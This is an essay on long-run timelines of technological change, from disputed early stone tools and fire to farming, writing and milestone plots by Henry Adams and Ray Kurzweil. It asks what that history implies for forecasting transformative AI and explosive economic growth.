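# Long-run timelines of technological change and what they imply for forecasting transformative technologies

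## The long timeline of technology and the forecasting question

A long-run timeline of technology lists inventions by date, from the first stone tools more than three million years ago to today's AI systems. Historians use such timelines to describe the past, and some forecasters use them to reason about the future. Most of the entries fall in the last two centuries, which these forecasters take as a sign that another very large change may be near. Max Roser, who founded the data website Our World in Data, drew one such timeline for its article *Technology over the long run* (2023).

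Roser's timeline begins at the centre of a spiral with the first use of stone tools, which he dates to 3.4 million years ago based on cut marks on two fossil bones from Ethiopia. Each turn covers 200,000 years, and the line makes twelve turns, or 2.4 million years, before it reaches the control of fire. The last 12,000 years would fill about 6% of a single turn, which leaves no room for agriculture, the wheel, writing and everything after them. Roser therefore unrolled the end of the spiral into a line and gave those 12,000 years more space. He stretched the line again from 1800 because inventions become so frequent. For example, the Wright brothers' first flight (1903) and the moon landing are only 66 years apart.

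Roser also drew the timeline on one even scale. Most of that version is almost empty, with nearly all the inventions crammed into the right-hand corner. If the line were a metre long, the last 12,000 years would take up about three and a half millimetres, and everything since 1800 less than a tenth of a millimetre. He rejected this version for his main picture because he wanted readers to see when each breakthrough came and how change sped up within the last few millennia. In the main picture, a centimetre covers very different numbers of years in different places, so readers cannot judge the rate of invention from the spacing of the labels.

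Roser mainly uses the picture to show how much technology changes within a lifetime. For most of history, people grew old with the technologies they had known as children. In recent generations, people have commonly lived to see things that were unimaginable in their youth, and Roser expects to as well. He adds that technology has also become more powerful, from stone tools to gene editing, and that the public should therefore not leave its future to technologists.

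Roser also argues that intelligence drives innovation, so if machines supplied some of that intelligence, changes that now take decades might happen in a year or less. This claim is conditional and gives no date. For timing, Roser turns to the opinions of AI experts, which are a different kind of evidence from the spiral. The spiral is consistent with the next transformation coming in either 2030 or 2230.

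### Measuring change

To predict a date from a timeline, a forecaster needs something to measure and a rule for how it grows. Timeline entries are not much help because they normally mark *invention*, the first time somebody made a technology work. Most people's lives change later, during *diffusion*, as the technology spreads. Our World in Data's *Technological Change* notes that new technologies are often expensive and at first reach only the richest.

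Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is a current example. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put its users at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of 2026, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. The world figure for the second quarter was 18.8%, according to a report on Microsoft's update by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). A timeline would give generative AI a single date some years ago, although about four in five people of working age were still not using it in mid-2026.

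A simple chart of scientific and technological progress is hard to make, as Holden Karnofsky acknowledges in *This Can't Go On* (2021). Forecasters therefore rely on *gross world product* (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. GWP does not measure technology directly, but scholars have roughly estimated it for thousands of years back.

The *growth rate* is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year: an economy that produces 100 units one year and 103 the next has grown by 3%. The *doubling time* is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large. At a steady 2% that is 35 years, and dividing 70 by the percentage gives a fair approximation for other low rates. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, as David Roodman of Open Philanthropy points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which works out at about 3.7%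 a year. (Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and much of the work on this question comes from its staff.)

*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. At 2% a year, an economy of 100 units reaches 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. Exponential growth can also be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" just means fast. At 0.1% a year, doubling takes about 700 years.

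Karnofsky argues that economic growth at today's pace is a passing phase. If the economy grew 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. The current pace could give way to stagnation, a further explosion in growth, or collapse, but the calculation does not show which to expect or when.

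Growth can also be faster than exponential, with the percentage rate itself rising over time. In *hyperbolic growth*, one form of this, the rate rises as a power of the quantity's own size. The difference is easiest to see on a *logarithmic scale*, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are evenly spaced. Roodman's series for GWP rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. At one centimetre per tenfold increase, the whole rise takes up a little under five centimetres. On an ordinary chart of that height, the starting value would be about a thousandth of a millimetre above zero.

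On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a rising growth rate appears as a line that gets steeper. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, charts both patterns. US output per person since 1870 follows a nearly straight line, growing at about 2% a year, while world output over the last 2,000 years curves upwards. Much of the disagreement about the long record is over which of these two charts forecasters should extend.

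### What counts as transformative AI

These forecasters want to predict when *transformative AI* will arrive, a term with two common senses. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the older definition, which is AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

He admitted that this leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed test with several ways to pass. AI would qualify if it could do all the work needed from human scientists to develop a technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It would also qualify if it could do, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages. Finally, it would qualify if surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI became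 the main driver of such a transition. The test does not require AI to be conscious or to have the full range of human abilities.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered the definition underestimated how large a change it describes, perhaps because it sounds like popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

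Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to clear up the confusion by dividing the term into three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain in a way that is practically irreversible, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI does this across most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is what Karnofsky meant. Two people who both predict that AI will be transformative can therefore expect very different amounts of change if one is thinking of electricity and the other of industrialisation.

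The second sense puts a number in place of the comparison. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a forecast of AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, explained it in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. She means AI systems capable of making economic growth ten times faster, because growth went from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it. Ten times today's rate comes to about 20 to 30% a year, the figure that Davidson quotes from her draft report. Converting growth rates into doubling times gives some idea of the size of the claim:

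| Annual growth | Doubling time | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | early farming-era GWP, in Davidson's rough sequence |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | a later stage of the same sequence |
| 2% | 35 years | output per person in the richest economies since 1900 |
| 3% | 23 years | recent GWP |
| 20% | 3.8 years | lower bound of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | upper bound of Cotra's range; Davidson's line for "explosive growth" |

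*Explosive growth* is a related term. Davidson uses it for GWP growth above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition that requires GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and output rose to 80 the following year, it would have grown by 33% that year without a technological explosion.

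AI could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI without meeting Cotra's. It might change work, war and government as deeply as industrialisation did while world output went on growing at a few percent a year. The industrial revolution itself never brought world growth anywhere near 20% a year. Cotra's threshold is that high because it applies the industrial revolution's tenfold increase in growth to a much faster starting rate.

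Economists have recently used "transformative AI" to mean a capability, whatever its effects turn out to be. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (2025), Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a conference where they asked participants to assume that very powerful AI exists, such as a "country of geniuses in a data center", and to work out what follows. One participant, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still slow innovation. If Jones is right, someone who correctly forecasts when such AI is invented may still be many years off about when it transforms the economy.

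### The argument in four premises

Karnofsky's 2016 essay has the shortest version of the argument from history. He argues that there have been two epochal transitions in about 10,000 years, one within the last 300, and that new technologies and ideas largely drove both, so it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. This makes a third transition conceivable but gives little indication of when it might happen. The fuller argument, pieced together from Karnofsky, Roodman and Davidson, needs four premises.

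1. *The pace of change has risen.* Karnofsky points to Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which starts in 4 million BC but spends 553 of its 654 pages on the years after 1500. He grants that such books may favour the recent past. The premise would be in trouble if the crowding came mostly from which inventions left traces and which ones compilers thought worth listing.

2. *The rise follows a regular pattern.* By Davidson's account, world growth took thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%, and one simple formula fits the estimates back to 10,000 BCE. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looked for a similar regularity in lists of milestones. A history of a few unrelated jumps would count against this, and so would early figures too rough to have any reliable shape.

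3. *The pattern will continue.* Extend Davidson's sequence and growth reaches 30% within a few decades. Evidence that the cause of the earlier acceleration has stopped working, with nothing to restart it, would count against the premise.

4. *AI is the likely channel.* Roser's reason is that intelligence produces innovation. Davidson's is that AI able to replace human labour in production and research could set off a loop, in which more output pays for more AI systems and these produce more ideas. It would count against this if essential steps stayed slow however capable the AI became, or if some other technology looked likelier to bring the change.

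Forecasters rely on this argument to different degrees. Those who want a date have to extrapolate the pattern, and the strongest warnings are about doing this. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even, but they caution that the prediction stretches models beyond the conditions in which they have been seen to work. The more sceptical debater in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* has the same worry, because economists simplify their models to suit the period they are explaining, and those simplifications may cause errors when the models are applied to other periods.

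Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) makes a more modest claim. It responds to people who find the idea of transformative AI too wild to take seriously. They argue that the world economy has grown at a few percent a year for some two centuries, and that growth should already be speeding up if AI were about to revolutionise everything. Karnofsky replies that growth looks steady on a chart that starts in 1950, but on one that starts in 5000 BC the line bends until it is nearly vertical. He offers this as a reason to lower the burden of proof on forecasts of transformative AI, and says it is not his main forecast.

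Davidson reaches a similar view, which he calls the "ignorance story". Growth has risen a great deal before and nobody fully understands why, so it would be rash to rule out another rise. He gives more weight to the recent steady trend when predicting the near future, because the data are newer and better. The further ahead he looks, the more weight he gives to the long-run trend.

The premise about AI does not depend on the other three. Someone could think the historical pattern is an illusion and still expect AI to transform the economy, based on what AI systems can do. The pattern could also be real and continue through a technology that nobody has identified yet.

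## The pace of invention from stone tools to writing

Estimates of how much technological change has sped up depend partly on how slow it was at the start, the period with the thinnest evidence. Our World in Data bases the start of Roser's spiral on two scratched bones, and its date for fire on burnt remains from a single cave. Archaeologists have argued over the bones since 2010, and newer finds have complicated the date for fire.

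### The first stone tools

The bones come from Dikika in Ethiopia, from sediments at least 3.39 million years old. They carry a dozen marks, which the discoverers attributed to someone cutting off meat and breaking the bones open for marrow. Scientific American's *Did Lucy's species butcher animals?* noted that the team found no stone tools there. The case therefore rests on the marks. Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo, an archaeologist in Madrid, and his colleagues objected that animals leave similar scratches when they tread on bones.

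Jessica Thompson of Emory University tested the objection in 2015 by collecting other fossils around Dikika and comparing the damage. The marks on these fossils looked like trampling, according to EARTH Magazine's *Butchery or trampling?*, but those on the two original bones were bigger and differed in character. Thompson concluded that butchery was still the best match. Domínguez-Rodrigo and Alcalá (2016), in *3.3-Million-Year-Old Stone Tools and Butchery Traces?*, were not convinced. Thompson's fossils came from at least six kinds of ancient setting, including lakes, river channels and swamps, and the two researchers saw no reason to expect damage from all of these to resemble damage at one spot.

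The oldest tools found so far come from Lomekwi, west of Lake Turkana in Kenya. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues, in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*, reported anvils, flakes and *cores*, the stones from which toolmakers strike flakes. Archaeology Magazine's *Oldest Stone Tools Unearthed in Kenya* (2015) reported that one flake fits back onto its core, which is hard to explain as an accident. The main dispute is over the tools' age. Domínguez-Rodrigo and Alcalá noticed that the excavated tools all lay in a strip less than three metres wide at the front of the trench, where erosion had exposed the old sediment or left only a little loose debris on top. The debris on the slope also contains tools, so younger tools may have moved down into the older sediment.

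Harmand's team rejected this in a reply subtitled "Interpretation Without Accurate Evidence Is Fantasy". Four years later Archer, Aldeias and McPherron (2020), in *What is 'in situ'?*, again questioned whether the tools lay where their makers had left them, although McPherron had led the work on the Dikika bones. The two finds also support each other less than they seem to. Domínguez-Rodrigo and Alcalá point out that the Lomekwi report cites the Dikika cut marks as evidence, while Thompson's paper cites the Lomekwi tools.

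If both finds were rejected, the record would begin about 2.9 million years ago at Nyayanga, also in Kenya, according to the dates in a review by the Cambridge archaeologist Alastair Key (Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*). Key thinks deliberate stone flaking began earlier, and he used the spacing of the oldest known sites to estimate statistically how much earlier. His estimate is 3.89 million years ago if the disputed Lomekwi site is included, and 3.15 to 3.44 million if it is not.

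Stone technology may have had no clear beginning. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) found in *Flake production* that capuchin monkeys in Brazil produce sharp flakes by accident while cracking nuts. Early *hominins* (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) could have used accidental flakes or naturally sharp stones long before anyone struck a flake on purpose, and archaeologists would struggle to recognise these as tools.

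### Using fire and making it

Roser's date for fire comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, where researchers found burnt bone and plant ash about 1 million years old. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues have since tested small animal bones from a deeper layer, between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old (*New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, 2026). They shone blue light on the bones, which makes strongly burnt bone glow red when viewed through a suitable filter, and checked the results with infrared spectroscopy. Both methods identified all 32 white and grey bones from that layer as burnt. The bones lay about 30 metres inside the cave, too deep for a wildfire to reach, so hominins probably carried the fire in.

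They probably could not light a fire, though. Marin-Monfort and colleagues think that hominins took fire from wildfires and kept it going until it went out, and they found no sign of cooking. Roser's entry is for both controlling fire and cooking with it. The evidence for that is better at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, where people built fires repeatedly about 790,000 years ago and left charred food plants and fish (John Hawks, in *Sparking ancient fires*).

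Evidence of people *making* fire is much rarer. Until December 2025, the oldest known evidence came from Neanderthal sites in France and was about 50,000 years old. A British Museum team then reported evidence about 400,000 years old at Barnham in eastern England. Scientific American's *Ancient humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than scientists realized* lists what the team found: a patch of sediment repeatedly reddened by fire, four handaxes shattered by heat, and two small fragments of iron pyrite. Pyrite gives off sparks when struck with flint and does not occur naturally within almost ten miles of the site.

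The team did not find the scratches that striking leaves on flint. Hawks adds that one of the two fragments was a surface find, and that pyrite near a hearth does not prove that anyone used it to light that fire. Wil Roebroeks of Leiden University told Metcalfe for *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (2025) that the team seemed to be stretching the evidence. Dennis Sandgathe, usually a sceptic about such claims, found the evidence compelling but thinks fire-making was exceedingly rare at the time. Hawks takes nearly the opposite view. He dismisses the idea that hominins relied on lightning for hundreds of thousands of years, and says that people who depend on fire seldom need to light a new one because they mostly keep coals alive and carry them along.

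### Why the oldest find is only a latest possible date

The oldest known example of a technique shows that somebody had invented it *by* then. How long before is another matter, and the gap can be enormous. These are some of the dates that moved between 2023 and 2026:

| Technique | Previous oldest evidence | Newer find | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaking stone in the Oldowan style, the earliest well-defined tradition | 2.6 million years | 2.9 million years (Nyayanga, Kenya) | 2023 |
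| Making bone tools systematically | about 0.5 million years | 1.5 million years (Olduvai Gorge, Tanzania) | 2025 |
| Making fire | 50,000 years | 400,000 years (Barnham, England) | 2025 |
| Bringing fire into a cave | about 1 million years | 1.07 to 1.79 million years (Wonderwerk, South Africa) | 2026 |

All four dates moved earlier. Revisions usually go in that direction, because a date moves later only if someone discredits or redates the oldest find.

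The chance of finding an early invention depends as much on its material as on its age. Stone lasts for millions of years, while wood, hide and plant fibre normally rot. Archaeologists reported in 2023 that people at Kalambo Falls in Zambia had notched and joined two logs about 476,000 years ago. The logs survived only because they stayed waterlogged. Evidence of early fire-making may be missing for the same reason. Andreu Ollé, an archaeologist who works at Atapuerca in Spain, told Science Media Centre Spain for *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* (2025) that he thinks making fire by rubbing plant materials together is easier than using minerals. Rubbing plant materials together leaves almost nothing to find, so the archaeological record may be missing the easier method.

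Uneven preservation can make invention appear to speed up even when it does not. Suppose people invented one stone tool and one wooden tool every 100,000 years. Archaeologists would find the stone tools, miss nearly all the wooden ones, and estimate about half the true rate. Later people worked in pottery and metal, which survive, and eventually left written records of things made from materials that decay. The measured rate would then rise even if people were no more inventive than before. Older sites are also scarcer, so the gap between a technique's invention and its first surviving trace tends to be longer for early techniques.

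The twelve turns of Roser's spiral between stone tools and fire would shrink to between five and six if the gap started with Nyayanga and ended at the oldest possible date for Wonderwerk. They would grow to more than fifteen if it started at Key's estimate of 3.89 million years and ended with the hearths in Israel. The gap is too uncertain to give a reliable rate of invention. But even the shortest estimate is 1.1 million years, while everything from farming to spaceflight fits into about 12,000. Many early inventions may be unknown because the wood has not survived, but the number would have to be implausibly large to remove the acceleration.

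### Counting the steps in a stone tool

One way around the problem is to compare stone tools only with other stone tools. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured how complicated tools were to make by breaking each manufacturing sequence into *procedural units*, which Paige compares to the steps in a recipe. A 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three.

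They wanted to know when toolmaking became too complicated for people to work out without building on earlier generations' knowledge. This building up is *cumulative culture*. For a baseline they used tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which people with no experience tried to flake stone, and flaking at random. These sequences took between one and six steps. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges for the archaeological tools:

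| Period | Steps per tool | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | up to three times its upper limit |

Rotting wood cannot explain this pattern. Later periods may have more surviving sites, and a larger sample is more likely to include both unusually complicated and unusually simple tools. This could explain a rise in the highest count, but not the rise in the lowest count from one to four to five.

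The result supports the idea of a very long slow period followed by a faster one, though even the faster period was slow. If the highest count grew at a constant rate from 7 to 18 over the last 600,000 years, it doubled about every 440,000 years. Three broad periods are too few to show whether the rise followed the kind of formula that forecasters want to extend.

The apparent pace of invention also depends on the measure. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compares chimpanzee tool use with Oldowan toolmaking and the later Acheulean tradition, known for its handaxes. Acheulean sequences had the deepest structure, with more steps nested inside other steps, but Oldowan sequences had the most separate rules. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that a growing number of inventions doesn't prove that technology is getting more complex, since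 people can keep adding new things no more complicated than the old ones. A timeline of inventions and a count of steps therefore measure different kinds of progress, and one could speed up without the other.

### Population size and lost techniques

If each generation builds on the last, it also has to learn what the last one knew, and it may fail. Joseph Henrich built a model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most do worse than their teacher, but they vary, and occasionally one does better. With α for how far a typical copy falls short and β for how much the copies vary, the model gives:

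change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The last term is the natural logarithm of N because a larger group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the teacher. The skill holds steady when ln N equals α/β − 0.577, the point at which gains and losses cancel out. Maintaining the skill takes about 616 learners if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β. A small group can therefore maintain simple techniques indefinitely while its difficult ones slowly decay.

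Henrich's example was Tasmania, which the economist Michael Kremer also included in his comparison of isolated regions. The rising sea cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people, who used only about two dozen kinds of tools. They had no bone tools, fishhooks, nets or fitted winter clothing. Their ancestors had made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record more than 3,000 years ago. Henrich argued that after the sea rose, too few people were learning from one another to maintain the harder skills.

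In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether larger populations had more complex technology by counting the kinds of tools that ten island societies used for fishing and gathering seafood. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people as Malekula and between five and six times as many kinds of tools. Between these extremes, the number of tools followed population only loosely. Yap had 43 kinds with under 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000.

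Krist Vaesen and three colleagues criticized the whole approach in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that Henrich's result depends on learners seeking out and copying the best person available, and that the link with population can vanish if people learn in other ways, such as mostly from their parents. The evidence from living hunter-gatherers is also mixed. In some comparisons, the risk of going hungry in a harsh environment predicts toolkit size better than population does.

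Tasmanians may have lacked some tools for other reasons. If people had used bone points to sew warm clothes during the ice age, they would have needed them less once the climate warmed. Some mainland tools may have arrived only after the rising sea cut Tasmania off, so Tasmanians would never have had them.

Henrich, Boyd and others replied that N in the model is the number of people who share knowledge, wherever they live, and that the population of one territory is a poor substitute. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to test on the distant past, because nobody knows who learned from whom half a million years ago, and even the total population is very uncertain.

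A recent model of fire use gives population a smaller role. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) models a group of Neanderthals who could start a campfire only from a wildfire. The number of people who know how to do this shrinks at a constant percentage rate between wildfires and returns to its maximum each time the group uses one. If fewer than one expert is left when the next wildfire comes, the group has lost the skill. Irregular gaps between wildfires were by far the strongest cause of loss, and the number of experts mattered least, partly because doubling the number of experts delays the loss only by the time it takes half of them to forget.

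People have lost useful techniques. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues collect examples, including canoes in the Torres Islands, pottery on several other Pacific islands, and fire-making among the Sirionó of Bolivia, who took fire from their neighbours when their own went out. After an epidemic in the 1820s killed the elders of the Polar Inuit in Greenland, the survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could no longer make them. Large populations have lost techniques too. Builders in many parts of Europe stopped using concrete after the Roman Empire collapsed.

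Flaking stone, the most basic skill, seems to have been harder to lose. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key and Williams, 2025) found no gap between Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to do it. Individual groups could still have forgotten without leaving a gap in the record, if their neighbours kept making tools.

Marie Soressi of Leiden University told Science News, in *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, that people may well have invented fire-making and then lost it because there were so few of them. A timeline doesn't show such losses because it marks only the first appearance of a technique, so readers assume the technique stayed in use. Preservation bias makes early inventions look later than they were, but forgotten inventions can make a technique look established hundreds of thousands of years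 before most people had it.

### Farming and writing

Several peoples invented farming independently. *Current Perspectives and the Future of Domestication Studies* (Larson et al., 2014) identifies at least 11 regions where people domesticated plants or animals without learning it from elsewhere. People in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East were growing cereals by about 11,500 years ago. Farmers in China started with rice and millet, those in Mexico with squash and maize, and those in New Guinea with taro and bananas. Farming in eastern North America started only about 5,000 years ago.

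This suggests that somebody was likely to start planting wherever people knew their wild plants well and had reason to want more of them, so farming did not depend on one brilliant person or a lucky accident. A forecaster who understood those conditions might have predicted it. The timing is harder to explain, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and all the known beginnings of farming fall within the last 4% of that. If each region had had the same small chance of inventing farming every year, some should have done so much earlier.

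A shared cause would explain why farming began in several places at about the same time, and climate is the obvious candidate. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that the ice-age climate made farming impossible. It was dry and swung sharply within decades, and the air held about a third less carbon dioxide, which slows plant growth. The climate then became warmer and steadier across the world at about the same time. But climate cannot be the whole explanation, because archaeologists have found no evidence of farming in an earlier warm period about 125,000 years ago. People may have lacked the knowledge or the numbers to farm then, so a forecaster would have needed to consider those factors as well as climate.

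Writing has few independent origins, and contact between regions makes some of them uncertain. The clearest cases are Mesopotamia by about 3300 BCE, China by about 1200 BCE and Mesoamerica by about 500 BCE, perhaps some centuries earlier. Egyptian writing is nearly as old as Mesopotamian, but goods and ideas passed between the two regions, so Egyptians may have heard that writing was possible and devised their own signs. Sequoyah did something similar in the 1820s when he created a script for Cherokee. He could not read English but knew that English speakers wrote. Mesoamerica is the best evidence for independent invention because its people had lost contact with the Middle East long before writing began there.

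In all three regions, writing appeared roughly 6,000 to 7,000 years after farming began. This similarity is weak evidence of a fixed schedule, because the figure depends on when planting a few crops starts to count as farming. In Mexico, that choice alone can shift it by a thousand years. People in New Guinea still had no writing when Europeans arrived, after about 7,000 years of farming. The Inca governed millions of people and kept their accounts on knotted cords, but no one has shown that they had writing.

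## Lists of milestones as evidence of acceleration

Stone tools, fire, farming and writing came at shorter and shorter intervals, and several authors have tried to forecast from that pattern. They list major events in history, measure the gap between each event and the next, and plot the gap against how long ago the event happened. If the gaps shrink in a regular way, they extend the trend to estimate when the next events will happen. The method needs only dates, so it can cover periods long before anyone recorded output or patents. But the authors choose which events to include, and that choice may produce the trend.

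### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography headed 1904, the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the power that people got from coal. He estimated that this power roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines got three or four times as much power from each ton in 1900 as in 1840. He checked the rate against steamships. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower in 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

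Doubling every ten years is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration in Adams's law comes from the slower rates he assumed for earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He supposed that progress doubled every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century and carried a similar rate back to 1400. He wrote that "theory may assume what it likes" until specialists agreed on better numbers.

Adams (1909), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, divided history into phases of thought and proposed that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. His "mechanical" phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The religious phase before it therefore lasted 90,000 years, and the electric phase after it would last about 17 and a half, until 1917. A final "ethereal" phase of about four years would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the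 mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts Adams as a forerunner of today's predictions and gives his date as 2025 or earlier. The 2025 date was his fallback, and neither date was derived from coal data. The rule also has a fault that better data could not fix, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 30 decades, which gives a square root of about 5.5 decades, or 55 years. If Adams had counted in decades, the same rule would have put the limit in about 1978.

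### Kurzweil's law and his plots

Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that any evolutionary process, including biological evolution and technological change, speeds up because each stage provides better tools for making the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further.

Each individual technology follows an *S-curve*, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil argues that a new method takes over when the old one nears its ceiling, so successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. His main example is computing, where electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits.

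Kurzweil estimated that the rate of *paradigm shifts*, or changes of basic method, was doubling every decade. On that basis, the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The arithmetic roughly holds, since a pace that doubles every decade adds up to nearly 15,000 years of progress over a century, and he thought the doubling was speeding up. He expects a *singularity* around 2045, meaning a period of change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life.

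The milestone plots appear in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Both axes are logarithmic. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. The points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

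Kurzweil knew that readers might suspect his choice of events, so he drew a second plot from 15 lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scattered more widely but followed the same line, and he concluded that the acceleration did not depend on his selection. A third plot used 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had derived from lists of this kind. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) started with 302 dates from 13 sources and merged those that fell close together.

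The plots do not quite match the law. If the gap after each event is half the event's age, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by a gap of 500 years, and one 500 years ago by a gap of 250. The gap takes 500 years to halve the first time and 250 the next, and it shrinks to zero at the present day. This pattern is hyperbolic, meaning that the rate of events becomes infinite at a finite date. If the gap instead halved every ten years, as Kurzweil's estimate implies, it would never reach zero.

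### Why the line may come from memory

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was playing connect-the-dots with an arbitrary set of milestones. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that his trends became clearer as he added more points, and he challenged Lanier to name a calculating device from around 1901 that offered better value than those of 2001. This is a good defence of his graphs of computing, because anyone can add another machine and measure it. It doesn't help much with the milestones, because adding more lists averages out one author's quirks but cannot remove a bias that all the authors share.

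Lists of milestones probably share a bias toward recent events, because people know the recent past in much finer detail than the distant past. A list written today may have separate entries for the personal computer and the World Wide Web, but only one for the invention of farming, which took many people thousands of years.

Suppose important inventions have always arrived at the same rate, one every ten years. A historian in 2000 cannot list them all, so she picks one from about 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago and so on. These are evenly spaced on a plot with a logarithmic scale for years before the present. A historian in 1500 picks inventions the same way, counting back from 1500.

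| Years before the historian's time | Date, writing in 2000 | Date, writing in 1500 | Gap to the next event on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,000 BCE | 98,500 BCE | 90,000 years |
| 10,000 | 8000 BCE | 8500 BCE | 9,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1000 CE | 500 CE | 900 years |
| 100 | 1900 | 1400 | 90 years |
| 10 | 1990 | 1490 | none yet |

The gap is always 90% of the event's age. Taking logarithms gives

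log(gap) = log(age) − 0.046

which is a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Both historians get exactly the same line. In 2000 it seems to show that history is rushing towards a climax in 2000, and in 1500 it points just as firmly at 1500. The true rate of invention never changed.

The axes make a straight line even more likely. The gap after an event is always shorter than the event's age, because the next event on the list has already happened, so every point lies below the diagonal. Most points will also lie fairly close to the diagonal if the list has at least one event in every tenfold stretch of time and the events do not bunch together. On a plot that covers ten orders of magnitude, even quite uneven spacing looks regular.

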